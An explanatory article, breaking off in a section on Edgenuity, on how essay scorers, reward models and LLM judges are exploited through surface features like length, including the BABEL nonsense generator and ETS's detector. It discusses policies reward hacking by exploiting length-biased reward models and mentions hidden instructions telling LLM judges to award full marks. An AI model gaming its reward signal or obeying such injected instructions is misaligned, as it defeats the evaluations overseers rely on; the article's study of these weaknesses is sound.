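# How learned text graders are exploited through surface features

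## How learned graders score text and how they can be exploited

A learned grader is a model fitted to human judgments that scores texts, classifies them or picks the better of two. Testing companies use such models to mark essays, online platforms use them to find abusive comments, and AI developers use them to compare and train chatbots. These users want to measure a quality that a computer cannot count directly, such as writing ability or the correctness of an answer, which testing specialists call the construct. The grader estimates the construct from proxies, which are measurable quantities that usually correlate with it.

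Many proxies are surface features, which are properties of a text that a writer can change without changing the construct. *Scoring Essays Automatically Using Surface Features* (Kaplan, Wolff and colleagues, 1998) includes essay length, sentence length, word length, and the number and types of grammatical errors among these features. Exploiting a grader means using surface features to raise the score it gives without a matching rise in the construct. A student can do this on purpose, and a training algorithm that searches for high-scoring text can do it without anyone intending it.

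### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page, a former high school English teacher, began Project Essay Grade (PEG), a research program on marking essays by computer, at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. To describe its central problem, he coined "trin" for an intrinsic variable that matters to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice, and "prox" for an approximation that a computer can measure, such as the proportion of uncommon words. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), a critique of machine scoring, calls these the construct and the proxy, and uses a private library to show how the two can differ. Walls of books suggest that their owner reads a lot, but interior decorators can buy books by the foot.

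*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) described the first trial. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12 of an American high school. The researchers guessed which countable features might correlate with those judgments and wrote programs to count thirty of them. They then used multiple regression to find the weighted combination of these counts that best predicted the teachers' ratings.

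The weighted counts correlated with the teachers' ratings at .71, which means that they accounted for about half of the variation. The figures for some of the thirty proxes show where that came from:

| Prox | Correlation with the judges | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length (standard deviation) | .53 | .30 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 |
| Words on a list of common words | −.48 | −.07 |
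| Commas | .34 | .09 |
| Essay length in words | .32 | .32 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 |
| Number of paragraphs | .06 | −.11 |

Word length and common words have the strongest correlations, but they overlap because common words tend to be short, so the regression splits the weight between them. Essay length has a modest correlation but the largest weight of the thirty features, because it adds information that the vocabulary counts lack.

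In a stricter test, Page applied weights from one set of essays to 138 essays by other students. He printed the correlations between five "judges" (four teachers and the computer) under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations ran from .44 to .61, and nothing in them identified the computer. Yet the program largely ignored word order, so a pupil's essay and a scrambled copy, which no teacher would have confused, would have received similar scores if they had the same words and punctuation.

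Page had revived PEG by the 1990s. *Magic Marker* (Viadero, 1995) reported that the newer version's scores correlated at about .88 with the average of six human judges on 300 essays from a test for licensing teachers. In a separate school trial, a student named Nicolas Wright got a high score for a grammatical essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club would expose children to rabid aardvarks, sharks in the swimming pool and tsunamis. The researchers answered that few students would risk failing a real examination, so most essays would be written in good faith, and that the computer could flag crank essays for a person to read. When asked about the worry that teachers would coach pupils to write longer essays, they said they did not plan to disclose the proxes, the measurable features PEG used to predict scores. Page still recommended that at least one person look at every essay, "at least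 for now".

PEG is still in use. Its current owner, Measurement Incorporated, says in *What We Do* that the system uses hundreds of handcrafted linguistic features and features derived from large language models. The company says it sends responses that PEG scores with low confidence to human raters.

### Three kinds of grader

The original PEG is a regression on hand-made features, the oldest kind of learned grader. Its designers decide what to count, and the computer turns each text into a row of counts x1, x2 and so on. The regression looks for the weights w that bring the sum

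score = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

as close as possible to the human scores on a training set. The same sum then scores new texts. Only predictive value decides the weights. Long words may improve an essay, or they may merely turn up in essays by pupils who also argue well; the fit is the same either way.

A reward model learns to score text from human choices rather than from a hand-made list. Chatbot developers use one in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. They call the chatbot the policy because they treat it as a rule for producing answers.

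The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out step by step. Suppose that every answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, so that the score r can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives

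P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two texts have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred over the other. A text that leads by one point has a probability of about 0.73, and one that leads by two points has a probability of about 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

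To obtain r, engineers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. They then train the model to reduce the average of the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs in the data. This loss is small when the model scores the annotator's choice well above the alternative.

The loss measures quality only through the annotators' choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model may learn length as a useful predictor of preference. A toy model whose score is a weight w times the length of the answer shows how this happens. At w = 0, the slope of the average loss with respect to w is minus one half of the average length difference between answers (chosen minus rejected). If the chosen answers are longer on average, increasing w from zero lowers the loss, so training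 makes w positive. A full model can also use other features, but length keeps some influence as long as it predicts choices that the rest of the model misses.

Some of a reward model's flaws come from its training labels. Annotators work under time pressure and disagree with one another, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits such labels perfectly will also reward a confident tone.

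An LLM judge is a large language model that a user prompts to score, compare or check texts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes this as a powerful model paired with judging instructions. The instructions may include a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge may assess one text at a time, compare a pair or rank a longer list, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging respectively. Users don't need to train the model on examples of the task, because it learned what people consider good during its earlier training. They usually measure its performance by how well its judgments correlate with human preferences.

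A widely copied prompt from the chatbot test MT-Bench asks the grading model to compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its choice briefly, and finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie. It also tells the model not to let the order or length of the answers influence it. Level of detail and length are hard to separate, because a more detailed answer is nearly always longer. Only a test can establish whether the verdicts follow the instruction about length.

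Anyone can see from Page's table what earns points, but reward models and LLM judges come with no such table. To test one of them for length bias, a tendency to favour longer text of equal quality, a researcher has to vary the length of an answer while holding its content fixed, then compare the scores.

### Why agreement with human judges does not imply robustness

The makers of all three kinds of grader defend them by reporting how closely they agree with human judges on a sample of texts. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) calls alignment with expert labels a central question for LLM judges and treats robustness to adversarial text separately. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* also measures agreement with people but does not cover resistance to attacks on the judge.

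Essay-scoring researchers recognized long ago that agreement with human raters proves little about a grader. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, which describes the Educational Testing Service's essay scorer, Attali and Burstein (2006) pointed to the common finding that a program that considers only an essay's length agrees with human raters almost as well as they agree with one another. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they wrote. They added that human ratings are unreliable, which limits how well any measure can agree with them. A grader that counts words and a far better one can both come close to that limit, so their agreement rates will barely differ.

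An agreement rate is an average over only the texts in the sample. Once writers know that a score matters and have some idea of what raises it, they submit different texts, and the old rate no longer applies to the texts the grader receives.

An example with invented weights gives a sense of scale. Suppose that raters mark honest essays on a scale from 1 to 6. Essays of 300 words average 3 points and essays of 550 words average 4, because pupils with more to say write more. A regression on length alone then yields

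score = 1.8 + 0.004 × number of words.

The rule does well on essays like these. But if a pupil adds 500 empty words to a 300-word essay worth 3 points, the rule adds 0.004 points per word, raising the score to 5. A human rater would still give the essay 3, or less because the padding is tedious to read.

Whether anyone exploits the rule depends on the effort it takes. Suppose padding an essay takes ten minutes, while improving its argument takes an hour, adds 100 words and raises the essay's true worth by a full point. The rule adds 2 points for the padding and 0.4 for the better argument, so padding raises the score thirty times as much per minute.

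Computer scientists study this calculation under the name of strategic classification. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) models a person with features x as choosing the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), where f is the grader's score and c is the effort or expense of the change. With a linear grader, the best feature to change is the one with the highest weight relative to the effort or expense of changing it, a ratio that *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) calls "bang per buck". If that feature reflects real improvement, the designer can keep the most accurate rule and lose nothing. If people can fake it, the grader can be exploited. Adding proxies to the grader does not solve this by itself, since a writer needs only one feature that is easy to change and has a decent weight.

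Page's team relied on secrecy, which makes it harder for a student who sits the examination once to find high-scoring text. Secrecy does little against a training algorithm, which doesn't need access to the weights because it receives a score for every attempt and may make a very large number of attempts. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If longer answers score slightly higher, the next batch will be slightly longer, and the next update starts from those longer answers. The optimisation pressure on the grader increases as a writer or an algorithm searches harder and longer for high-scoring text.

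A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, meaning the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order, can be misleading. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training the model scores only the policy's own outputs, which may look quite unlike the benchmark's. Experiments in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of this type, partly support this. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, but results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy descended from different base models or had trained on different kinds of prompt. Those drops show that a good benchmark score does not carry over to every use, but not that surface features were the cause.

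LLM judges have a similar weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The judges had scored well in validation on ordinary data, but accuracy fell as low as 45 percent for one judge on one model's answers, which is worse than guessing. Those answers differed from the validation data, but nobody had selected them to fool the judge, as a training algorithm in effect does.

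*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing a measure. The definition requires the proxy to correlate with true quality under that policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow because higher average speeds go with shorter commutes among ordinary human drivers. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true quality lower than it was under the base policy. In four realistic settings, including training a language model on human feedback, the correlation held at the start and broke down under optimisation.

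Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking strictly, so the padded essay would count only if it ended up worse than the original. Many researchers also use the term when the reward rises but true quality stops improving. The padded essay is exploitation even if the extra words do no harm.

The same definition suggests that if a proxy is trustworthy near the base policy, training should stay close to that policy. Developers already subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows with the policy's distance from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a related penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true quality, and that a proxy more strongly correlated with true quality needs a smaller penalty. The penalty limits real gains as well as false ones, so its strength is a compromise. Later experiments have measured how far a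 policy can move before true quality begins to fall.

### What does not count as exploitation

A feature such as length can increase because the text has improved. A pupil who finds a second argument will usually write a longer essay, and then the higher score is deserved. Miller and colleagues define gaming as a change that affects the prediction but not the true quality, and improvement as a change that affects both. They give the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If skill leads people to contribute, an applicant can raise their score by contributing more without becoming more skilled, but if contributing builds skill, it is worth encouraging. The correlation in the company's records is consistent with either explanation. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a grader that reliably encourages improvement is at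 least as hard as working out the causal relations among the features.

Even a crude proxy can lead to better writing. A pupil who is told that length counts may find that the easiest way to fill another page is to think of another argument. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a grader uses only a feature with no effect on quality and still induces improvement, because changing that feature together with one that does affect quality takes less effort than changing it alone. Much of the older theory excluded such cases by assuming that people who change their features never change their true quality. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops that assumption and allows both exploitation and improvement in one model. Essay revisions often involve some of each. If a revision raises the score by 2 points and the true worth by half a point,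 the remaining point and a half is exploitation.

Random scoring errors don't consistently favor any feature that a writer could target. Two human judges of the same essay correlate at only about .50 or .60, according to figures from Page and a colleague that Viadero quotes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the scores of single LLM judges noisy too. Averaging several independent judgments reduces random error, but it does not reduce a preference for length that all the judges share. If a student submits the same essay twenty times and keeps the best score, the gain comes from luck, and a fresh marking would probably erase it. Marking the essay again would not remove the 2 points for padding.

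Hidden instructions exploit a different weakness from surface features. An LLM judge receives its instructions and the text it is grading in the same input, so a writer can insert a sentence telling it to award full marks, as some researchers have done in manuscripts submitted for peer review. If this works, the judge has followed the writer's instruction rather than mistaken a surface feature for quality. PEG doesn't follow instructions, so it would only have counted the words in the sentence. The defences also differ, because a filter that deletes instructions addressed to the judge protects against this attack but not against padding.

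## The e-rater essay scorer and nonsense essays with high marks

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE for graduate school applicants and the TOEFL for English learners, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. ETS has described e-rater more openly than its competitors have described their systems, as Perelman acknowledged in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (2012). Those descriptions later helped Perelman and three students build a program that wrote nonsense essays tailored to e-rater. ETS and Perelman have disagreed ever since about what those essays show about how e-rater scores real candidates.

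### How e-rater computes a score

The first e-rater drew on more than sixty features, and the ones it used varied from one essay question to the next. Version 2, which Attali and Burstein described in 2006, has ten:

| Feature | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Errors of each kind per word, on a logarithmic scale |
| Organisation | Number of parts such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, compared with a five-paragraph essay |
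| Development | Average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are in general English |
| Word length | Average number of letters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Similarity to the words in essays on the same question that human raters have already scored |

To compute a score, e-rater first standardises each feature by expressing it as a number of standard deviations above or below the average essay. It then takes a weighted sum of these values, as Project Essay Grade did with its counts, and rescales the total so that the scores have the same average and spread as a human rater's.

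ETS can set the weights by linear regression on human scores or have experts choose them. In Attali and Burstein's regressions, organisation and development generally had the largest weights, while the two topic-vocabulary features together averaged 15 percent of the total weight. Even on a business school test that asked candidates to criticise an argument, features unrelated to the topic accounted for more than 70 percent of the weight.

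Length is not among the ten features, and Attali and Burstein tried to make their measures relatively independent of it. It affects the score all the same. Later versions define organisation as the logarithm of the number of parts n, and development as the logarithm of their average length, according to Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*. In an essay of L words the average length is L/n, and

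log n + log(L/n) = log L.

So if the two features have equal coefficients, the number of parts cancels out and only the length of the essay remains. Attali and another ETS researcher, Donald Powers, found in 2008 that they could replace both features with a word count, as Perelman notes. The error features in version 2 also favour longer essays, because the program adds one to every error count before dividing by the number of words. An error-free essay of 1,000 words therefore gets a quarter of the error rate of one with 250 words.

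ETS supplements the formula with checks called advisories. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, describe an advisory as a sign that the e-rater score is unreliable. Advisories flag essays that are off topic, too long, too short or too repetitive, that restate the question, or that have a structure the program cannot parse. In important examinations, ETS typically sends a flagged essay to a human reader. An essay with no flags keeps the score the formula gives it.

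### ETS's own tests

ETS began to study how people might mislead e-rater well before it introduced the program on the GRE in 2008. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited experts to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. The experts included writing specialists, linguists and people who knew about language testing or software, according to an annotated bibliography from NCTE, the American association of English teachers. Human readers also scored the essays for comparison.

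Writers found it much easier to make e-rater score an essay too high than too low. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) report in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* that 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high did so, compared with 10 of the 24 meant to score too low. A score built from proxies would tend to produce this asymmetry. Supplying the proxies is enough to get too high a score, which is easier than writing a good essay that lacks the usual signs of one, since most good essays are fairly long, orderly and free of errors.

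Two of the most effective tricks, repeating the same set of paragraphs several times and repeating a single paragraph with a slightly different first sentence, needed no expertise. Connecting phrases, sophisticated vocabulary and varied sentence structure also worked. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) explain in a summary of *Stumping e-rater* that ETS later added flags for such repetition, which send the essay straight to human raters. The warning in the original report applied only to important examinations that use automated scoring alone.

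Bejar, Flor, Futagi and Ramineni (2014) used a program to replace up to 5 percent of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, simulating candidates who had memorised a list of substitutions. According to Cahill and colleagues, between 80 and 90 percent of the e-rater scores did not change.

Perelman objects that 5 percent of the words is very few, just ten in a 200-word essay. The arithmetic supports the objection. In a 500-word essay, 25 substitutions that each add four letters raise the average word length by only 0.2 letters, and word length and vocabulary each had, on average, less than a tenth of the weight in Attali and Burstein's models. The experiment is good evidence that a few rare words gain little, but it doesn't show what an essay full of them would gain.

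### The BABEL generator

Defenders of automated scoring often replied to such experiments that expert writers could fool the machines but students could not. Perelman, who had directed writing programs at MIT, tested this claim with a computer program less intelligent than any student. He wrote the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in 2014 with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman calls the experiment a reverse Turing test because a machine had to tell human writing from computer-generated gibberish.

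BABEL takes one to three keywords from the essay question and produces an essay on them. Cahill and colleagues say it builds on the Dada Engine, a program that generates random text from a grammar, which is a set of rules for assembling sentences from interchangeable parts. The published samples reuse sentence frames with different words. Vacation, careers and "programme by a denouncement" are each the subject of a sentence that continues "has not, and in all likelihood never will be". Another frame produces "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" in one essay and a question about whether holiday is boisterous to gluttony in another.

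The team designed BABEL largely around the features that Attali and Burstein had published. It met once a week and had a working program after four weeks. The essays scored highly on all four engines that the team could reach:

- e-rater
- LightSide
- My Access, a classroom version of the IntelliMetric system from Vantage Technologies
- EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX

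Pearson had refused in 2012 to give Perelman access to its rival system, the Intelligent Essay Assessor, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about that system.

Perelman's detailed results concern e-rater. The team got access to it by paying for ScoreItNow, ETS's practice site for the GRE, where candidates get an immediate score from e-rater alone. BABEL normally wrote about 500 words because that was the limit for some of the other engines. E-rater accepted about 1,000, so Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. This roughly doubles the number of paragraphs without changing their average length, which raises the organisation feature without lowering the development feature.

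He obtained scores for 38 essays, 19 on each of the GRE's two tasks at the time (arguing a position and analysing someone else's argument). On a scale of 1 to 6, sixteen essays scored 6, eighteen scored 5 and four scored 4. His list of scores and word counts gives this breakdown:

| Length in words | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481–549 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 550–899 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
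| 900–949 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 950–999 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Fourteen of the sixteen top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, and the four shortest essays were the only ones to score 4. With student essays, this pattern would be hard to interpret because students who write longer essays often have more to say. The BABEL essays were all nonsense, so better content cannot explain why the longer ones scored higher. But length was not the only influence, since two essays of exactly 896 words scored 5 and 6.

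E-rater rejected one further essay of 1,071 words, and the site gave it a zero with an advisory that it was too long to score accurately. No advisory prevented e-rater from scoring the 38 shorter essays. The feedback on top-scoring essays included praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

BABEL's essays also contain grammatical errors. One opens with "Careers with corroboration has not", and Perelman points to many article and preposition errors that e-rater missed. He cites studies finding that Criterion, ETS's classroom version of e-rater, caught about 25 percent of preposition errors and about 40 percent of article errors. An essay can therefore contain obvious mistakes that the error features don't count. A checker that flagged more errors would also mark more correct sentences as wrong.

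### ETS's detector

Cahill and colleagues, two researchers at ETS and one at Hunter College, accepted that e-rater over-scored these essays and tried to detect them. They chose 100 real exam questions at random, twenty for each of five writing tasks, and ran BABEL at least a thousand times on each question. They report 106,239 essays, although their counts for the five tasks add up to about 3,000 more. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a score of 4 or 5 and flagged none.

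A 2016 version of e-rater with new features for coherence and grammaticality did somewhat better. Many essays on three of the tasks fell to 3, but scores on the other two tasks barely moved. Perelman reads the published charts as showing that 5 was still the score for about three quarters of the essays on one of those two tasks, probably from a test for trainee teachers, and for almost all essays on the other, which asked learners of English to compare two sources. The test used BABEL's ordinary essays of about 500 words. Perelman expects that doubled essays would have scored higher, and his practice-site results make that likely.

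To build a detector for BABEL essays, the researchers chose genuine essays with similar e-rater scores on the same questions for comparison, so that the detector could not just learn that BABEL essays score highly. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 165,070 essays of both kinds, using only the features that e-rater already computed. It made no errors on another 41,260 essays.

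This was possible because BABEL essays have feature values that real candidates almost never produce. The researchers measured the difference with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It was 1.00 for vocabulary sophistication on every task and at least 0.97 for word length. For mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation, it was only 0.21 to 0.37, because good candidates also make few such errors.

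E-rater gave the nonsense essays high scores even though its own measurements of them were unusual. Cahill and colleagues suggest that this is because its formula uses the value of each feature without accounting for how common that value is. For example, suppose the formula adds 0.3 points for each standard deviation of vocabulary above the average. Nearly all candidates lie within two standard deviations of the average, so vocabulary changes their scores by at most 0.6 points. A generated essay that reaches six standard deviations gains 1.8 points. The regression's training data contained no essay like that, so the formula extends the same straight line to score it.

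A linear formula also adds the points for each feature separately. Without an additional term combining the two, it cannot make the reward for vocabulary depend on whether the essay makes sense, whereas human readers value a rare word when it suits its sentence. A decision tree can combine conditions and set thresholds, so it can use the extreme vocabulary that earns points in the formula to identify BABEL essays.

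The detector also had to avoid flagging real candidates' essays. Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from actual examinations and report 76 flags in their abstract. Their table of flags by task adds up to 90, with 76 from a single task, so the abstract seems to have left out the other four tasks. Either way, the rate is about one essay in 5,000. Of the 90 flagged essays, human raters had given 58 a zero or marked them unscorable, scored 31 as 1, and scored one as 2. One flagged essay was a misspelled account of a teacher's views on flatworms that misused words like "perusing" and "conceivable".

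This detector identifies BABEL essays very well, missing none and wrongly flagging few real essays. These results don't measure how well it would catch a person who borrows some of BABEL's methods, because the training data contained no essays known to be written that way.

The researchers also tried a more general approach, measuring whether the words of an essay belong together. They represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, which a program called word2vec had learned from 100 billion words of news so that related words would have similar lists. They defined an essay's cohesion as the average similarity over all pairs of its content words. Depending on the task, BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096, and genuine essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The two groups hardly overlapped on four tasks but overlapped considerably on the source-comparison task, where e-rater had given BABEL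 essays the highest marks.

An average over all pairs does not depend on word order. A sensible essay with its words scrambled would have exactly the same cohesion as the original, and so would any nonsense made of words from one subject. Cahill and colleagues call the measure promising but say it needs more research. They also propose looking for verbs with impossible subjects or objects, which would identify nonsense within a single sentence.

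ETS planned to build the classifier into e-rater. In an exam, a flagged essay would go to a human reader, and on a practice site with no human readers it would receive a zero. ETS later obtained a patent on the method, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023).

### What candidates can do in an examination

Both sides agree that nobody could write BABEL prose during an exam, and Cahill and colleagues doubt that students could do it even from memory. Perelman therefore calls the detector "a solution in search of a problem". He and his students built BABEL as an extreme demonstration, and he thinks the danger is that candidates will memorise its elements, such as long words, redundant pairs of adverbs and ways to pad a paragraph.

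In 1983, before e-rater existed, Kenneth Bruffee described a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which student after student had used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. The human readers recognised the coaching immediately, but Perelman argues that a program would have rewarded it.

In a 2012 ETS study, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China much higher than human raters did, by 0.60 standard deviations on the task of arguing a position. They suggested that coaching schools might be responsible. Candidates can memorise large chunks of well-organised text and reproduce them on almost any question. Human raters may mark such an essay down because it does not quite address the topic, while e-rater gives it credit for its grammar and structure.

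Another possible reason, according to Perelman, is that e-rater misses many of the article errors that Mandarin speakers make. But Wendler and Bridgeman report that essays from Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin, showed no such gap, which favours an explanation based on local teaching over one based on language. The coaching explanation is still a conjecture. A later ETS study of score differences between groups found that e-rater was too lenient on language errors and tended to overvalue long essays, which may also have contributed.

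Testing companies now treat memorised text as a practical problem. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025), by researchers at Pearson, says that weaker candidates may use memorised templates to fool automated scoring. It describes a detector for these templates and stresses that such models need regular updating. *AutoESD* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes ETS's own system for finding copied texts. Perelman was right that this kind of preparation deserved attention, but both companies have responded with more detectors, the approach he criticised.

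The published experiments leave a wide gap between Bejar and colleagues' essays, which had at most one word in twenty changed, and BABEL's, which are entirely nonsense. A coached candidate would write something in between. Cahill and colleagues cite Bejar's synonym study when they doubt that a partly nonsensical essay would fool e-rater as successfully as a fully nonsensical one. They also concede that BABEL essays may be easier to detect than essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text.

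### The protection that human readers give

ETS's main answer is that e-rater does not decide the result of an important examination alone. When its score is far from a human rater's, another person reads the essay and ETS typically discards the machine's score. A BABEL essay on the real GRE might get 1 from the human and 5 from e-rater. A second human would then read it, and the candidate would end up with about 1. The 38 scores from the practice site are therefore evidence about e-rater, but a poor guide to the final scores the same essays would have received in the full examination.

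The human rater's protection against milder exploitation depends on how ETS combines the two scores. In 2014 ETS used what it called a check score model on the GRE, in which the human score stood if e-rater roughly agreed with it. E-rater could trigger a second reading but never contributed points. ETS researchers had recommended this model partly because of the inflated scores from mainland China. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, then made an empirical case for letting e-rater contribute to the result. By 2020 ETS stated on its website that it averaged the two scores if they closely agreed.

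Suppose a padded essay deserves a 3 and gets a 3 from the human rater but a 4 from e-rater. Under the check score model, the final score is 3. If a one-point gap counts as close agreement, averaging gives 3.5, and no second human reads the essay. Averaging therefore allows gains that are too small to count as a disagreement, which are the gains a coached student could plausibly obtain.

One good reason to include e-rater's score is that human raters are inconsistent, while a program gives the same essay the same score every time. Attali and Burstein compared the scores of nearly 2,000 school pupils who had each written two essays. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at .59, and the average scores of two human raters correlated at .58. In a separate study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, scores from one human and e-rater together predicted other indicators of writing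 skill, such as samples of coursework, almost as well as scores from two humans.

These results show that e-rater measures something stable that is related to writing ability, at least among candidates who mostly write in good faith. But a pupil who habitually writes long essays will also get consistent scores from one essay to the next.

### Length in human scores

Human raters can catch nonsense, but their scores on timed essays also track length closely. Perelman compared results from College Board research, a study by Beckman and his own data from MIT, and looked at how much of the variation in human scores length could account for:

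| Time allowed | Variation in scores that length accounts for |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40 to 60 percent |
| One hour | About 20 percent |
| 72 hours | 10 percent or less |

Perelman also cites a study of untimed psychology essays, with a limit of 1,250 words, in which length explained only 1.7 percent of the variation in scores. He concludes that the link between length and score comes mostly from short essays on unfamiliar subjects, which hardly exist outside examinations.

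The comparison combines different students, tasks and raters, so time is not the only thing that changes from row to row. Assignments with more time also tend to specify a length. If nearly everyone hands in about 1,200 words, length varies too little to explain much of the difference in scores, whatever the raters think of it. The direction of the pattern is believable, but the figures do not isolate the effect of time.

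The correlation also doesn't prove that raters like long essays for their own sake, since Cahill and colleagues see a natural link between writing well under time pressure and writing a lot. A human reader can at least object to padding. Mark Shermis, a prominent supporter of automated scoring, ran Lincoln's Gettysburg Address through several early scoring programs, and the 271-word speech received only 2s and 3s.

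### Essays written by language models

Length plays a smaller part in a later test that used essays written by language models. Zhong and colleagues asked ten models from 2023 and 2024 to answer two GRE questions in about 500 words, and collected 100 essays per question from each model. Both e-rater and professional GRE raters scored the 2,000 essays, and the human raters didn't know that a computer had written them.

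E-rater gave the essays from each of the ten models a higher average score than the human raters did. Essays by GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, averaged 5.32 from e-rater and 4.67 from people. The gap was largest for the weakest model, Meta's original Llama, whose essays averaged 4.04 from e-rater and 1.82 from people. The human raters gave 78 percent of the Llama essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5 percent of them a 4 or higher. The researchers attribute the over-scoring to nearly flawless language with shallow content. Unlike BABEL, which Perelman's team built to fool e-rater, these models were not designed to do so.

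In *AI-assisted Writing*, an article on ETS's website, Hao (2026), one of the researchers, argues that the results do not mean e-rater is flawed. When people write without help, good grammar and clear organisation usually accompany good reasoning, and Hao argues that generative AI has broken this connection. He adds that this mainly affects unsupervised writing, since examination centres can keep AI tools out. He recommends screening for AI-written essays where the rules forbid them, and giving more weight to evidence and reasoning in scoring.

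The defence fairly describes what ETS trained e-rater to do. But Powers and colleagues' experts had separated language from reasoning well before generative AI, using repeated paragraphs in 2001, and BABEL did the same with random sentences in 2014. Language models have since made this possible for any student.

### How ETS uses e-rater now

On the GRE, a person still reads every essay. ETS's guidance on understanding scores says that e-rater scores the essays as well. ETS averages the human and machine scores if they closely agree, and otherwise uses the average of two human scores. ETS published this procedure in 2020, and Inspira Advantage (2026), an admissions consultancy, describes the same one. Analysts also check all essays with software that looks for similar texts. ETS's practice site, *ScoreItNow! Online Writing Practice Service for the GRE General Test*, still gives scores from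 e-rater alone.

The TOEFL has moved further towards automated scoring. ETS has described a process in which a human and the AI both evaluated every response, and a second human stepped in if they disagreed. For the new version of the test, introduced on 21 January 2026, ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) says its "proprietary AI scoring engine" scores the writing and speaking answers. Human ratings are used to train the engine and oversee it.

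Accounts differ on how many TOEFL answers people still read. Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT*, a guide for applicants, says that both human raters and an AI engine evaluate the answers. TOEFL Resources, a test preparation site, quotes an ETS document saying that AI does most of the scoring and "human raters review a sample of the machine-scored responses". If the ETS document describes the current test, most essays have no human score to compare with the machine's, and ETS must rely on its automated checks to decide which essays a person should see.

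## Automated marking of school and university answers

A short-answer question tests whether a pupil knows something, such as why a city grew rich or what an experiment showed. The pupil writes a sentence or two, and style counts for little. The simplest marking programs measure that knowledge crudely, by checking whether the answer contains certain words.

### Keyword lists on Edgenuity

Edgenuity sells online courses to secondary schools. In 2020, six months into the pandemic, more than 20,000 American schools were using its platform, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. That autumn Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50 percent on his first history assignment. As Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* recounts, the mark came back less than a second after he submitted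 his answers, and his mother realised that a computer had marked them.

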